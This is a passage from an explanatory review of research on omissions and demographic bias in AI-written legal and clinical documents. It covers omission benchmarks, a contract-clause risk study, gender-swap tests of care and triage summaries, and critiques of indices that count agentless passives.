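| Omission | 60.0% | 58.2% |

The models were barely better at detecting omissions than a rule that ignores the summary. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, had an F1 score of 0.93 for invented content across the benchmark's four tasks, but only 0.53 for omissions. Some weaker models did badly because they answered yes to almost everything, but GPT-5.4 answered yes and no about equally often.

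The models did worst with lists of relevant precedents. In the omission test, they judged only 33% of these lists correctly, which is worse than random guessing and well below the 76% they would have got by always giving the more common answer. This is most likely because most of the lists were incomplete and the models kept accepting them.

The models had to reply with a single word, which gave them little chance to work through a judgment. Fox and colleagues found that clinical judges improved on omissions when they had room to reason. The sample is also small, with omission figures based on 11 source items for summaries and ten for precedents.

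Even so, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a different experiment, *BRIEFME*, which used US Supreme Court briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court. They deleted one heading from a brief's table of contents, renumbered the others and asked models to find the gap. Llama-3.1-70B found it in only 18% of cases. When the researchers marked the gap, GPT-4o wrote headings that an LLM judge rated 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 for the lawyers' own. Models were therefore much better at writing a convincing argument for a known gap than at finding the gap, although the two results come from different models.

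### The clause study

Narayanan and Singh studied drafting, where the model must supply the legal content itself. They tested four small, inexpensive models (GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). The requests covered 22 types of clause, such as confidentiality, termination and limits on liability, in three kinds of contract (between businesses, with consumers and with governments). Each request also targeted one of 34 failure modes, such as the clause being invalid, incomplete or ambiguous. One request for every combination would produce 22 × 34 × 3 = 2,244 clauses per model, or 8,976 in total.

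A panel of language models scored each clause on nine dimensions:

- legal soundness
- clarity
- completeness, including exceptions, notices and remedies
- fit with the deal
- compliance with regulations
- allocation of risk between the parties
- consistency with the rest of the contract
- drafting conventions
- stability when the request changes

Scores run from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (illegal, void or likely to end in litigation). A clause's overall risk is its worst score on any dimension.

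$$\text{risk of a clause} = \max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_9)$$

Suppose a clause scores 1 on eight dimensions and 4 on completeness. Its average is (8 × 1 + 4)/9 = 1.33, so it looks nearly ready to use. Under the worst-score rule it rates 4, because good grammar and a sensible structure can't make up for a missing exception. The omission pipeline that Fox and colleagues designed similarly flags a note for one missing critical fact, however complete the rest is.

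| Level | Meaning | Clauses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready to use | 2,120 | 23.9% |
| 2 | Generally safe | 1,493 | 16.8% |
| 3 | Ambiguous or risky | 3,222 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Problematic or possibly unenforceable | 2,027 | 22.9% |
| 5 | Highly dangerous or likely to cause litigation | 7 | Under 0.1% |

The share of clauses at level 4 or 5 ranged from 12.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 27.9% for Gemini. Level 4 clauses were most common in consumer contracts (27.2%), where the law often overrides what the parties agree, and least common in government contracts (19.3%).

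Several of the faulty clauses sound normal. The liability cap without exceptions for fraud or breach of confidentiality came from GPT-5.4 Nano, the best performer. Another clause reads "This Agreement shall be governed by applicable law" but doesn't identify a jurisdiction. Narayanan and Singh also found wording that lets a provider use a customer's content "to improve services" but leaves unclear whether that includes training an AI model.

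The rates don't show how often an ordinary AI-drafted clause fails. The requests were designed to probe weak points, and none of the models was a specialist legal tool or among the strongest general-purpose ones.

### Checking the scores

The published totals don't quite match. The risk table adds up to 8,869 clauses, the total also given in the paper's conclusion, but the results section reports 8,956 scored outputs. The difference matters little, because even if all 87 extra outputs belonged at level 4, the share at level 4 or 5 would rise only from 22.9% to 23.7%. The paper also reports that 47.9% of GPT-5.4 Nano's consumer clauses were ready to use. This seems to be a mistake, since the model's overall result and its results for the other two kinds of contract imply about 37%.

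The worst-score rule creates a larger uncertainty because it magnifies false alarms. Suppose a panel scores sound clauses, and each of the nine scores has an independent 2% chance of being a mistaken 4. The share of sound clauses that end up at level 4 is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^9 \approx 0.17$$

An error rate that would hardly affect an average could thus cause one in six sound clauses to be labelled problematic. Narayanan and Singh don't report how often the panel made such mistakes, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows that the rule needs an accurate scorer.

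The scorers were GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model assessed the clause, then ranked the other models' anonymized assessments. The final scores came from the highest-ranked assessment alone, not from an average or a majority vote. If only one model identified a missing exception, that finding would count only if that model's assessment ranked highest.

Gemini scored the clauses and also wrote some of them. It had the smallest share of clauses at level 1 and the largest at levels 4 and 5, so it did poorly despite any favouritism towards its own drafts. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and the top-ranked GPT-5.4 Nano, which raises a similar concern about first place. Scorers unconnected to the models being tested could settle whether favouritism affected either result.

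People reviewed about 10% of the outputs. Narayanan and Singh selected some from across different categories and others because the panel had rated them severe or something unusual had triggered a review. Reviewing severe ratings is a good way to find false alarms, but it can't reveal a missing exception in a clause that the panel passed as ready to use. The paper gives no figure for how often the reviewers agreed with the panel.

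The panel might detect omissions better than the clinical judges, which were close to chance, because its scoring guide specifically covered missing exceptions and the usual exceptions to a liability cap are standard legal knowledge. But the panel still had to work out which exceptions each clause needed. Without a test on clauses with a known exception deleted, there is no basis for trusting it to notice missing exceptions reliably. Many of the 23.9% of clauses rated ready to use could therefore lack exceptions they need.

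The panel could also have flagged a missing fraud exception that a full contract would cover elsewhere. The models wrote each clause on its own, but a real contract might include a general clause stating that nothing in the agreement limits liability for fraud.

### What lawyers scored

Comparisons by lawyers avoid having models grade other models, but many produce only an overall verdict. In September 2025, the benchmarking group LegalBenchmarks.ai published a comparison of 13 AI tools and human lawyers on 30 contract-drafting tasks. According to LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025), the lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 73.3% of the time and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one draft out of 30.

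The scoring could easily have missed omissions. According to Label Studio, whose software the researchers used, language models decided the clear-cut cases, while people ruled on disputed ones and made spot checks. An obvious mistake would probably attract attention, but if a draft lacked an exception and no model noticed, it would look like a clear-cut pass and a person might never review it.

Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) reports that on tasks with serious enforceability risks, specialist legal tools gave explicit warnings 83% of the time and general-purpose tools 55%, while the lawyers gave none. The lawyers may have thought they were being asked only for a clause, not for advice about it. A warning doesn't fix a clause, but it gives the next reader a reason to check for the problem.

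To identify missing provisions, a rater needs a rubric, a list of specific things the document should contain. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with simple preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, using different prompts for each level. Practising attorneys scored some documents against rubrics and, in other cases, chose the better of two.

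The attorneys' preferences matched the intended order far more closely than the rubrics did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (where 1 is a perfect match) compared with 0.15. The preferences also took less than half as long. Single preferences were much less reliable, since attorneys favoured the document meant to be better only 67% of the time. The order became clear when Yang and colleagues combined many judgements.

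This result doesn't show that preferences are better than rubrics for finding omissions. An experienced lawyer judged that the different prompts produced a realistic range of quality, but the weaker documents may have been less polished or persuasive without omitting more of the required content. If so, the similar rubric scores were correct. A preference also doesn't show what the losing document lacked, or whether the winning one lacked it too.

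Some comparisons don't score omissions separately. The law firm Allens (2025) had 23 senior lawyers mark AI answers to questions on Australian law out of 10, with five points for substance, three for citations and two for clarity, so an omission could lower only the substance mark. In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), professors compared answers to students' questions and preferred the AI's over their colleagues' 75% of the time. They also marked the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often. That category could include answers that mislead by omission, but the published result doesn't report those separately.

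In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) asked 50 law students to rate work by five models and a junior lawyer on criteria including comprehensiveness. One task was to summarise a dispute about insects in a drink served at a hotel. Claude 3's summary got the highest average ratings, and 61% of the raters thought a human had written it, but some noticed that it had left out finer points of the complaint or the hotel's rebuttal. Anyone who saw only the average ratings, and not the raters' comments, would miss these omissions.

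| Study | What raters judged | Where an omission would show |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBenchmarks.ai, reported by LawNext | Whether a draft was reliable | As one possible reason to fail the draft |
| Yang and colleagues, rubrics | Specific required elements | As a lost point, if the rubric lists the element |
| Yang and colleagues, preferences | Which document was better | Nowhere |
| Allens | Substance, citations and clarity | In the substance mark |
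| Stanford University | Which answer was better, and whether it could mislead or harm | Possibly in the second judgement |
| Hemrajani | Helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness | In the comprehensiveness rating |

None of the headline results includes a separate figure for adverse authority, meaning statutes or earlier decisions that count against the client. A memo that cites only favourable cases can be accurate, well organised and pleasant to read, so a rater has to know about unfavourable cases or look them up to mark it down for omitting them.

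### Lawyers working with AI

Lawyers can correct an AI draft before using it, so several experiments have tested people and AI together. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

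Later AI tools helped more than earlier ones. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. The students did some tasks with a tool that draws on legal sources and others with a model that reasons before it answers. Both significantly improved quality on some tasks, mostly in litigation rather than transactional work such as drafting contracts.

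These grades can't show whether people restore what an AI draft left out. A student could raise a memo's grade by making the argument clearer without adding any of the missing content. To distinguish clearer writing from restored content, researchers would have to know what the original draft left out.

The contract-drafting comparison gives a rough idea of how much lawyers correct AI drafts. Artificial Lawyer reports that lawyers alone were reliable 56.7% of the time, AI alone 57% and lawyers using AI 61.5%. If lawyers' failures were unrelated to the AI's, and a lawyer could always fix an AI draft on a task they would have got right alone, the pair would fail only on tasks where both would have failed alone.

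$$1 - (0.433 \times 0.43) \approx 0.81$$

The actual figure was almost 20 points lower. The same tasks are probably hard for both lawyers and AI, which would explain some of the shortfall. Lawyers may also have accepted faulty drafts on tasks they could have done properly themselves.

The form of AI assistance could matter too. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students AI-written summaries of legal complaints, AI highlighting of the complaints, or neither. Highlighting cut the time needed by 30% without lowering quality. It also lets readers find passages the AI didn't select, which a summary leaves out.

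### Where the answer key for a clause comes from

If a clinical note omits a penicillin allergy, an auditor can point to where the patient mentioned it in the consultation. An auditor usually can't do this when a liability clause lacks an exception for fraud, because the client may have asked only for "a limit on our liability", with no mention of fraud in the request or the background documents. The answer key has to be based on the client's goals and the law that governs the contract.

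Those two sources can support different conclusions. In a hypothetical deal, a hospital buys record-keeping software, and the draft contract caps the vendor's liability at the fees paid.

| Missing exception to the cap | For the hospital's lawyer | For the provider's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A serious gap, because the provider could try to rely on the cap after deceiving the hospital | Also a risk, because a court might refuse to enforce the cap |
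| Breach of confidentiality | A serious gap, because a leak of patient records could cost far more than the fees | Probably an advantage, because the provider's liability stays limited |

A reviewer who doesn't know which side the drafter represents can't decide whether the missing confidentiality exception is an omission. Narayanan and Singh's panel scored whether a clause allocated risk in a commercially plausible and legally defensible way. That is a reasonable test of fairness between the parties, but a clause that gives one client exactly what it wanted could score poorly. The LegalBench researchers, who are planning a second version of their collection of legal tasks for AI, likewise note that a clause can be technically correct but poorly suited to the client's tolerance for risk.

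The effect of a gap also depends on where the contract applies. Narayanan and Singh didn't tie their requests to a single legal system, although courts in different places may treat the same liability cap differently. The law also sometimes fills a gap. If a contract names no governing law, a court has rules for choosing one, so the parties can still resolve a dispute, though with less certainty. No comparable rule applies when a clinical note omits an allergy, and a prescriber may assume the patient has none.

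The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to tell the court about controlling authority that directly opposes the client's case if the other side has not. A brief that leaves out such a decision is defective, even though the client would prefer the omission. An AI tool may have difficulty finding such a decision. In tests by Woo and colleagues, the best search method put the precedent that a brief had cited among its top five results only 31.5% of the time.

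One way to write an answer key is to have lawyers do the task. The data company micro1 did this for a benchmark of contract negotiations over software services, in which attorneys marked up the other side's drafts. It found that the edited contracts showed what the attorneys changed, but not why each issue mattered or how they weighed it against the rest of the negotiation. The benchmark therefore pairs the edited contracts with rubrics based on the decisions the attorneys considered most important at each stage. With only the edited contract as a key, a scorer could count an exception as missing even if the attorney had added it only to trade away later.

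## Tests that change one detail of the input

Researchers can detect some kinds of selective omission without an answer key. They change one detail of a case, such as the person's gender or the reader's job, have a model write up both versions and compare the results. If summaries of men's records tend to mention something that summaries of otherwise identical women's records leave out, gender is affecting what the model includes, which no single summary could reveal.

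The usual standard for these tests is counterfactual fairness, which means that the output for a person would stay the same if that person belonged to a different group. A researcher can't observe the same patient as both a man and a woman, but can easily give a model both versions of a record. As *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains, a difference between the two outputs shows that the change had an effect, but not why. A researcher can draw that conclusion only after ruling out chance.

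### A worked example

Suppose a social worker's record contains five facts that matter, and a model summarises it twice, once for each gender.

| Fact in the record | Summary for Mr Hall | Summary for Mrs Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 84 | Included | Included |
| Lives alone | Included | Included |
| Has arthritis in both hands | Included | Included |
| Needs help with washing every morning | Included | Missing |
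| Daughter visits on Sundays | Missing | Included |

Every statement in both summaries is true, so each scores 4/4 for support. Each also scores 4/5 for coverage. But a care manager who read only the summaries might arrange morning help for Mr Hall and none for Mrs Hall.

One pair proves little, because a model can write different summaries of the same text. The researcher might therefore repeat the test on 100 records of people who need help with washing.

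| Which summary mentions washing | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the man's | 20 |
| Only the woman's | 5 |
| Neither | 15 |

The men's summaries mention washing 80% of the time and the women's 65%. The gap comes entirely from the 25 pairs that differ:

$$\frac{20 - 5}{100} = 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

If gender had no effect, those 25 pairs should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. A 13 to 12 split would have the same number of differing pairs but show no sign of a preference for either gender. A swap study therefore needs to report the direction of the differences as well as their number.

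The 15 pairs in which neither summary mentions washing count as equal treatment. A model that never mentioned washing would pass this test perfectly.

### Gender swaps in long-term care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied the method to social workers' short descriptions of older people's needs, taken from real records at a London local authority. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling and then wrote a version of each text with the gender swapped. Rickman discarded any pair whose two versions differed in sentence or word count, which left 617 pairs.

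Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, while BART and T5 dated from 2019 and were included as benchmarks.

$$617 \times 2 \times 4 \times 6 = 29{,}616 \text{ summaries}$$

That makes 14,808 pairs, although LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), gives the number as 29,616.

Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment (how positive or negative they sounded), how often they used words related to themes such as physical health, and how often they used each word. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences on any measure. Those from BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma's showed the most.

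| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| All mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The average gap in health content was modest: Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. The gender contrast in its use of "disabled" was striking, but the word appeared in at most 0.5% of the men's summaries (Gemma wrote 3,702 for each gender).

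One of the largest differences was in style. Gemma more often began a woman's summary with a sentence such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where it would simply state that a man had care needs. In a summary with a length limit, such an opening could leave too little room for a fact, though Rickman didn't test this.

Some pairs differed much more than the averages. In one, according to the man's summary, he had gone to hospital after a fall and been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Both descriptions are true, but a care manager could learn what the patient was treated for only from the man's summary.

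Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented diagnoses for men rather than omitting them for women. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 fabrications across the summaries from all four models. The differences therefore came mainly from omissions, which checking each claim in a summary would not detect.

The sentiment scores alone would have been misleading. A summary that lists someone's illnesses will often sound negative, but in social care those details can help a person get support. The more negative tone of Gemma's summaries for men therefore does not necessarily mean that the model treated men unfairly. The scores from the two sentiment tools were also barely correlated (0.09). Rickman rejected a third tool because it scored the original texts differently when only the gender changed.

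The statistical test for the themes probably overstates how certain the result is, because it treated every word as independent evidence even though six summaries per gender came from each record. But Rickman found the same pattern when repeating the analysis on about 400 synthetic case notes, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Rickman warns that biased summaries could lead to unequal care, because access to services depends on perceived need. The study didn't test whether care managers would make different decisions after reading the summaries. LSE also says it is unclear which models councils use.

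### Newer models and the effect of chance

Google responded that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the model was already in its third, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. This objection is reasonable because Rickman's results show how much models can differ.

NHS England's data science team has proposed a similar audit for hospital documents. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that swaps the patient's gender in synthetic notes so that LLM judges can compare the resulting discharge summaries. The paper reports no results from the tool. Anyone who uses it should first check that the judges give the same score to texts that differ only in the patient's gender, as Rickman did with the sentiment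 tools.

Most swap tests on newer models compare answers to medical questions, not documents. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one benchmark in which twelve models' accuracy differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. Such tests can miss bias in the text that accompanies an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on demographic bias in clinical models, points out that a model can give the same answer for two patients but add an assumption about one patient's lifestyle or pain.

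The triage test in *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) shows how chance can distort the results. Young and Matthews asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency cases from 1 to 5, using 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They then repeated the test with name, age and gender removed.

| Model | Pairs scored differently, gender swapped | Pairs scored differently, details removed | Times the woman was less urgent for each time the man was, gender swapped |
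|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews removed the details to see whether this would reduce bias, but the results also give a rough measure of chance. Without those details, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining difference in score is probably random. DeepSeek scored these pairs differently about as often as the gender-swapped ones, so its 12.0% is weak evidence that gender affected the scores. The direction of the differences is much stronger evidence, because DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man when the cases showed their gender, and equally often when they did not.

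Nemotron had by far the highest rate of differences, but its scores varied even more on identical cases, and the differences went in both directions almost equally. Removing a patient's age may make a case harder to score, so the third column could overstate the noise in the original test.

Young and Matthews concluded that all five models exceeded chance, using a threshold of 5%. When they ran 500 cases twice through Gemini, only 0.4% of the scores changed. That supports the threshold for Gemini, but the figures for identical cases suggest that 5% is too low for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron.

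Their swap also changed both the name and the gender. When they changed only the gender, Gemini's imbalance disappeared and DeepSeek's fell to 1.57. Gemini's imbalance seems to have depended on the combination of name and gender.

### Drug references in synthetic psychiatric records

In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) created 12,960 fictional patients by varying eight characteristics, including age, gender, ethnicity and diagnosis. Llama and Mistral models each wrote four kinds of psychiatric document for every patient.

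Llama's documents mentioned marijuana 25 times for White British patients and 1,189 times for Afro-Caribbean patients. The second figure covers two versions of the ethnicity, and so twice as many patients. Halving it gives about 595, which is still about 24 times the White British count. The adjusted counts for cocaine were 259 for White British patients and about 929 for Afro-Caribbean patients. Mistral's gap for marijuana was much smaller, with 26 mentions compared with about 39.

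The patient descriptions contained nothing about drug use, so Llama added the subject itself. Some mentions could be denials, such as "no history of cocaine use", so the counts don't show how many patients the model portrayed as drug users. The models also had to invent most of each document, which gave stereotypes more chances to appear than in a note based on a transcript.

Sharoff and colleagues also examined agency (whom a sentence presents as acting) and modality (wording such as "might" or "should") in the documents for 24 of the patients. They compared these features between models and types of document but not between groups of patients, so their published figures can't show whether, for example, care plans give Afro-Caribbean patients less say in their own treatment. Researchers could check this in the full set of documents.

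### Summaries for different legal roles

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) changed the reader named in the prompt instead of the person described. They took 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law, and had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise each one four times. One prompt named no role and another addressed a judge. The other two addressed a prosecutor and a defence attorney in criminal cases, and an attorney for each side in private law cases.

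Other language models listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, labelled each item as favourable or unfavourable to one party, and checked which items each summary included. As with coverage scoring, this starts from the source, but it adds a measure of slant:

$$\text{favourability} = \text{share of favourable items included} - \text{share of unfavourable items included}$$

If a summary includes 60% of the facts that help the defendant and 55% of those that hurt the defendant, it scores +5 percentage points. The table gives the average scores for criminal cases, with GPT-4o's assessment first and a DeepSeek model's second.

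| Summary written for | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | +4.7 / +4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 / +3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 / +1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 |
| Defence attorney | +1.2 / +4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 |

Summaries written for the defence and the prosecution differed by only one or two points on facts and about seven on reasoning. On facts, summaries written for no particular reader favoured the defendant more than those written for the defence attorney. In private cases, summaries written for the two attorneys differed by about two points on facts, and the assessing models gave different answers about which side the selection of reasoning favoured.

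Three annotators with Swiss legal training reviewed summaries of ten cases and saw a much stronger slant than the inclusion scores showed. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. Their agreement was only moderate, but the gap is large. Two summaries can include nearly the same points and still favour opposite sides through their order and framing, which the inclusion scores don't measure.

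The prompts probably explain much of this slant. The defence attorney prompt required arguments for the client and rebuttals of likely counterarguments, while the judge prompt required an impartial summary that began with the facts. Because the models were following these instructions, the result is weak evidence that they would slant summaries without being told to. A cleaner test would give every role the same instructions and change only the job title. Cho and colleagues worry that models could infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant summaries unasked, but they didn't test this.

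The attorneys' summaries also included fewer facts than the neutral ones. Lack of space can't explain this, because o1's defence summaries in criminal cases averaged 670 words, twice as long as the summaries it wrote without an assigned role.

Cho and colleagues tried to rule out chance by having o1 write three summaries for each role and case. Another model scored each summary's bias from 0 to 10, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the three runs. But that test measures whether one run tends to score higher than another across all the cases. Since nothing distinguishes the first run from the second or third, the test would usually find no difference even if individual summaries varied widely.

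Attorneys' summaries scored about half a point higher for bias than judges' summaries. After accounting for role and case, the scores still had a standard deviation of about 0.7. The average difference is clear across 200 cases, but a lawyer who compared a single pair of summaries could easily mistake random variation for bias, or the reverse.

### When the two versions should differ

Changing a person's gender in the input can change what belongs in the document. Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, for example in a history of mastectomy. Young and Matthews left 22 cases unpaired for a similar reason. These exclusions make the comparisons fairer, but the comparisons don't test how models handle such cases.

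Sharoff and colleagues note that doctors should generally avoid prescribing valproate, a drug for bipolar disorder, to women of childbearing age. If a model wrote identical notes for a man and a woman taking valproate, with no mention of pregnancy, the notes would pass a test that changes only the patient's sex, even though the woman's note has a serious omission.

One solution is to have experts judge the outputs, rather than assume that every difference is bias and every match is fair. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) had three palliative care experts assess GPT-4o's answers using bias rubrics. A clinician reading the woman's note about valproate could mark the missing warning as a defect, even though the note matched the man's.

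Even when two summaries should match, a difference between them doesn't show which one is better. In one of Rickman's pairs, Gemma called the man "a disabled individual" and the woman "a wheelchair user". The woman's description is more informative for a care manager. In another pair, Gemma gave the man a "complex medical history" and the woman a "medical history", then listed the same three conditions for both. Gemma may have played down the woman's needs or exaggerated the man's. To find out, a reviewer would have to return to the record and decide what a good summary should say.

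## Measuring who acted and who said so

In the invented note about a woman with stomach pain, the line "It was decided to stop warfarin" is true but doesn't identify the cardiologist who made the decision. Some critics argue that AI-written medical and legal text is full of such sentences, which make a decision look neutral and well founded without showing who made it. Software can count passives, but the counts from medicine and law are so far poor evidence for or against this claim. An experiment on news articles also found that a text can use fewer agentless passives than its source and still drop the person who did the harm.

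### Scores for missing agents and missing sources

In *The Grammar of Objectivity*, Startari (2025) argues that language models sound impartial because of their grammar, whether or not they have evidence. Startari attributes this to three constructions. The first is the agentless passive, as in "The report was approved". The second is nominalization, which turns an action into a noun, so that "the committee implemented measures" becomes "the implementation of measures". The third is a judgement attributed to no one, such as "It is advisable to proceed with caution".

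Startari proposes two scores for finding such text:

$$\text{agency score} = \frac{\text{clauses that name an agent}}{\text{all clauses}}$$

$$\text{reference score} = \frac{\text{authoritative claims with a verifiable source}}{\text{all authoritative claims}}$$

A text counts as high-risk if either score is below 0.30. By that rule, 64% of 600 medical texts and 57% of 400 legal texts were high-risk.

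The rule would also flag a lot of harmless writing. Many clauses in a clinical note, such as "she has asthma", name no agent because they don't describe an action. Suppose 15 of a note's 20 clauses describe symptoms and test results, and the other five all name the person who acted. The agency score is 5/20 = 0.25, so the note is classed as high-risk even though it leaves out no one who acted.

Both scores and both percentages appear only in the paper's abstract. The body uses a different measure, the Simulated Neutrality Index, or INS from its Spanish name:

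$$\text{INS} = \frac{P + N + M}{3}$$

P is the rate of agentless passives, N is the rate of nominalizations, and M is the share of sentences with an impersonal judgement. Each runs from 0 to 1. A text with an INS of 0.60 or more is high-risk, and one below 0.30 is low-risk. In the other half of the paper, 0.30 has the opposite meaning because a low agency score is bad.

Averaging three rates can also understate the problem the index is meant to find. If a text has more agentless passives than any other in the collection but scores zero on the other two measures, its INS is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33, which is only moderate risk. And because Startari scales P and N against the rest of the collection, the same text could score differently in a different collection.

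### What the first study counted

The paper is inconsistent about where the 1,000 texts came from. According to the abstract, they came from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and Westlaw, a legal database. According to the body, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 wrote them from prompts based on material in those databases. The abstract's examples are an oncology note from 2022 and an immigration decision from 2021. Both models were released in 2023, so if the examples were written in those years, neither model wrote them.

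On either description, the medical texts come from research papers, not consultations. Researchers conventionally write "patients were randomised" without hiding anyone's responsibility, so a high rate of passives in these texts is weak evidence about clinical notes.

The paper also gives two incompatible figures for agentless passives. One is that they appear in about 62% of sentences. The other is that 62% of sentences contain a passive of any kind and 78% of those passives omit the agent, which gives

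$$0.62 \times 0.78 \approx 0.48$$

Startari refers readers to an annex for details of the sample and margins of error, but that annex is a glossary.

A bigger gap is the lack of human-written text for comparison. The only comparison is with a rule-based system that has to specify who acted, where 13.2% of sentences had an agentless passive. That result can't show whether models leave out who acted more often than doctors or judges do.

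Ordinary human writing would fail one criterion in Startari's test, which classes a text as high-risk if more than half of its passives omit the agent. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) found that 13.5% of predicates in 2,000 news articles were passive and 11.6% were agentless passives. About 86% of the passives in those articles therefore omitted the agent, compared with 78% in Startari's texts.

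The published algorithm has a more basic fault. It counts a sentence as agentless if it has a passive verb and no grammatical subject, but the subject of a passive verb is the thing acted on, not the person who acted. The algorithm would therefore miss "the heparin was withheld", which has a subject ("the heparin") but doesn't say who withheld it. Startari designed it for Spanish, where writers often drop the subject, so it also makes the opposite error. It would count "Fue operado por la doctora Lee" ("He was operated on by Dr Lee") as agentless because the sentence has no stated subject, even though it names the surgeon.

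In the paper's abstract, Startari blames this kind of writing for wrong treatments and for rulings with no legal basis. But the study doesn't compare any score with an outcome, or even with whether readers could tell who had made a decision, so "high-risk" only labels a range of scores.

### An index that penalises sentence fragments

A second paper does include human notes. Startari (2025), in *Clinical Syntax*, compares 100 notes by clinicians with 100 by AI systems, including GPT-4 and a tool the paper calls Epic Scribe. The measure is the Syntactic Opacity Index. Annotators look for three constructions, and each has a weight:

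- an impersonal passive, such as "Bilateral opacities noted", scores 1
- a nominalization, such as "Evidence of bleeding", scores 2
- a fragment with no subject or verb, such as "No acute distress", scores 3

The index is the total divided by the number of clauses. In Startari's worked example, a note of 20 clauses has five passives, four nominalizations and three fragments:

$$\frac{(5 \times 1) + (4 \times 2) + (3 \times 3)}{20} = \frac{22}{20} = 1.1$$

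The human notes averaged 0.52 and the AI notes 1.27. The annotators agreed well on how to classify the clauses (kappa 0.86), so the problem lies in the weights and the choice of notes rather than in careless counting.

The published shares of each construction show where the difference comes from.

| Construction | Weight | Share of clauses in human notes | Share of clauses in AI notes | Effect on the gap |
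|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal passive | 1 | 12% | 29% | 0.17 |
| Nominalization | 2 | 7% | 18% | 0.22 |
| Fragment | 3 | 6% | 22% | 0.48 |

These effects add up to 0.87, a little more than the reported gap of 0.75, probably because Startari averaged the scores note by note. Fragments account for more than half of the total and passives for only a fifth.

Yet fragments are normal in clinicians' own notes. In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) had 59 physicians and four language models write up the same two psychiatric cases. In one excerpt, an internist listed the depressed patient's symptoms, wrote "appears depressed", noted a suspected cause and gave a treatment plan with no verb. The English translation has roughly four clauses: two fragments (3 points each), one passive, "is suspected" (1 point), and "appears depressed",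 which fits none of Startari's categories (0 points). The internist's excerpt would therefore have an index of (3 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.75, well above the average for Startari's AI notes.

Fragments are not a reliable mark of AI notes either. The models in the Japanese study wrote much longer notes than the physicians. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an interview study of doctors who use ambient scribes, one participant called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy", and many described shortening them. A doctor who cut such a draft down to fragments would worsen its opacity score.

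Startari's two sets of notes also describe different patients. The human notes came from training datasets and teaching archives, where authors may write in fuller sentences than they would on a busy ward. Arihisa and colleagues avoided the difference in patients by having everyone write up the same cases. However, they measured length, repetition and vocabulary, and did not count how often a note left out who had acted.

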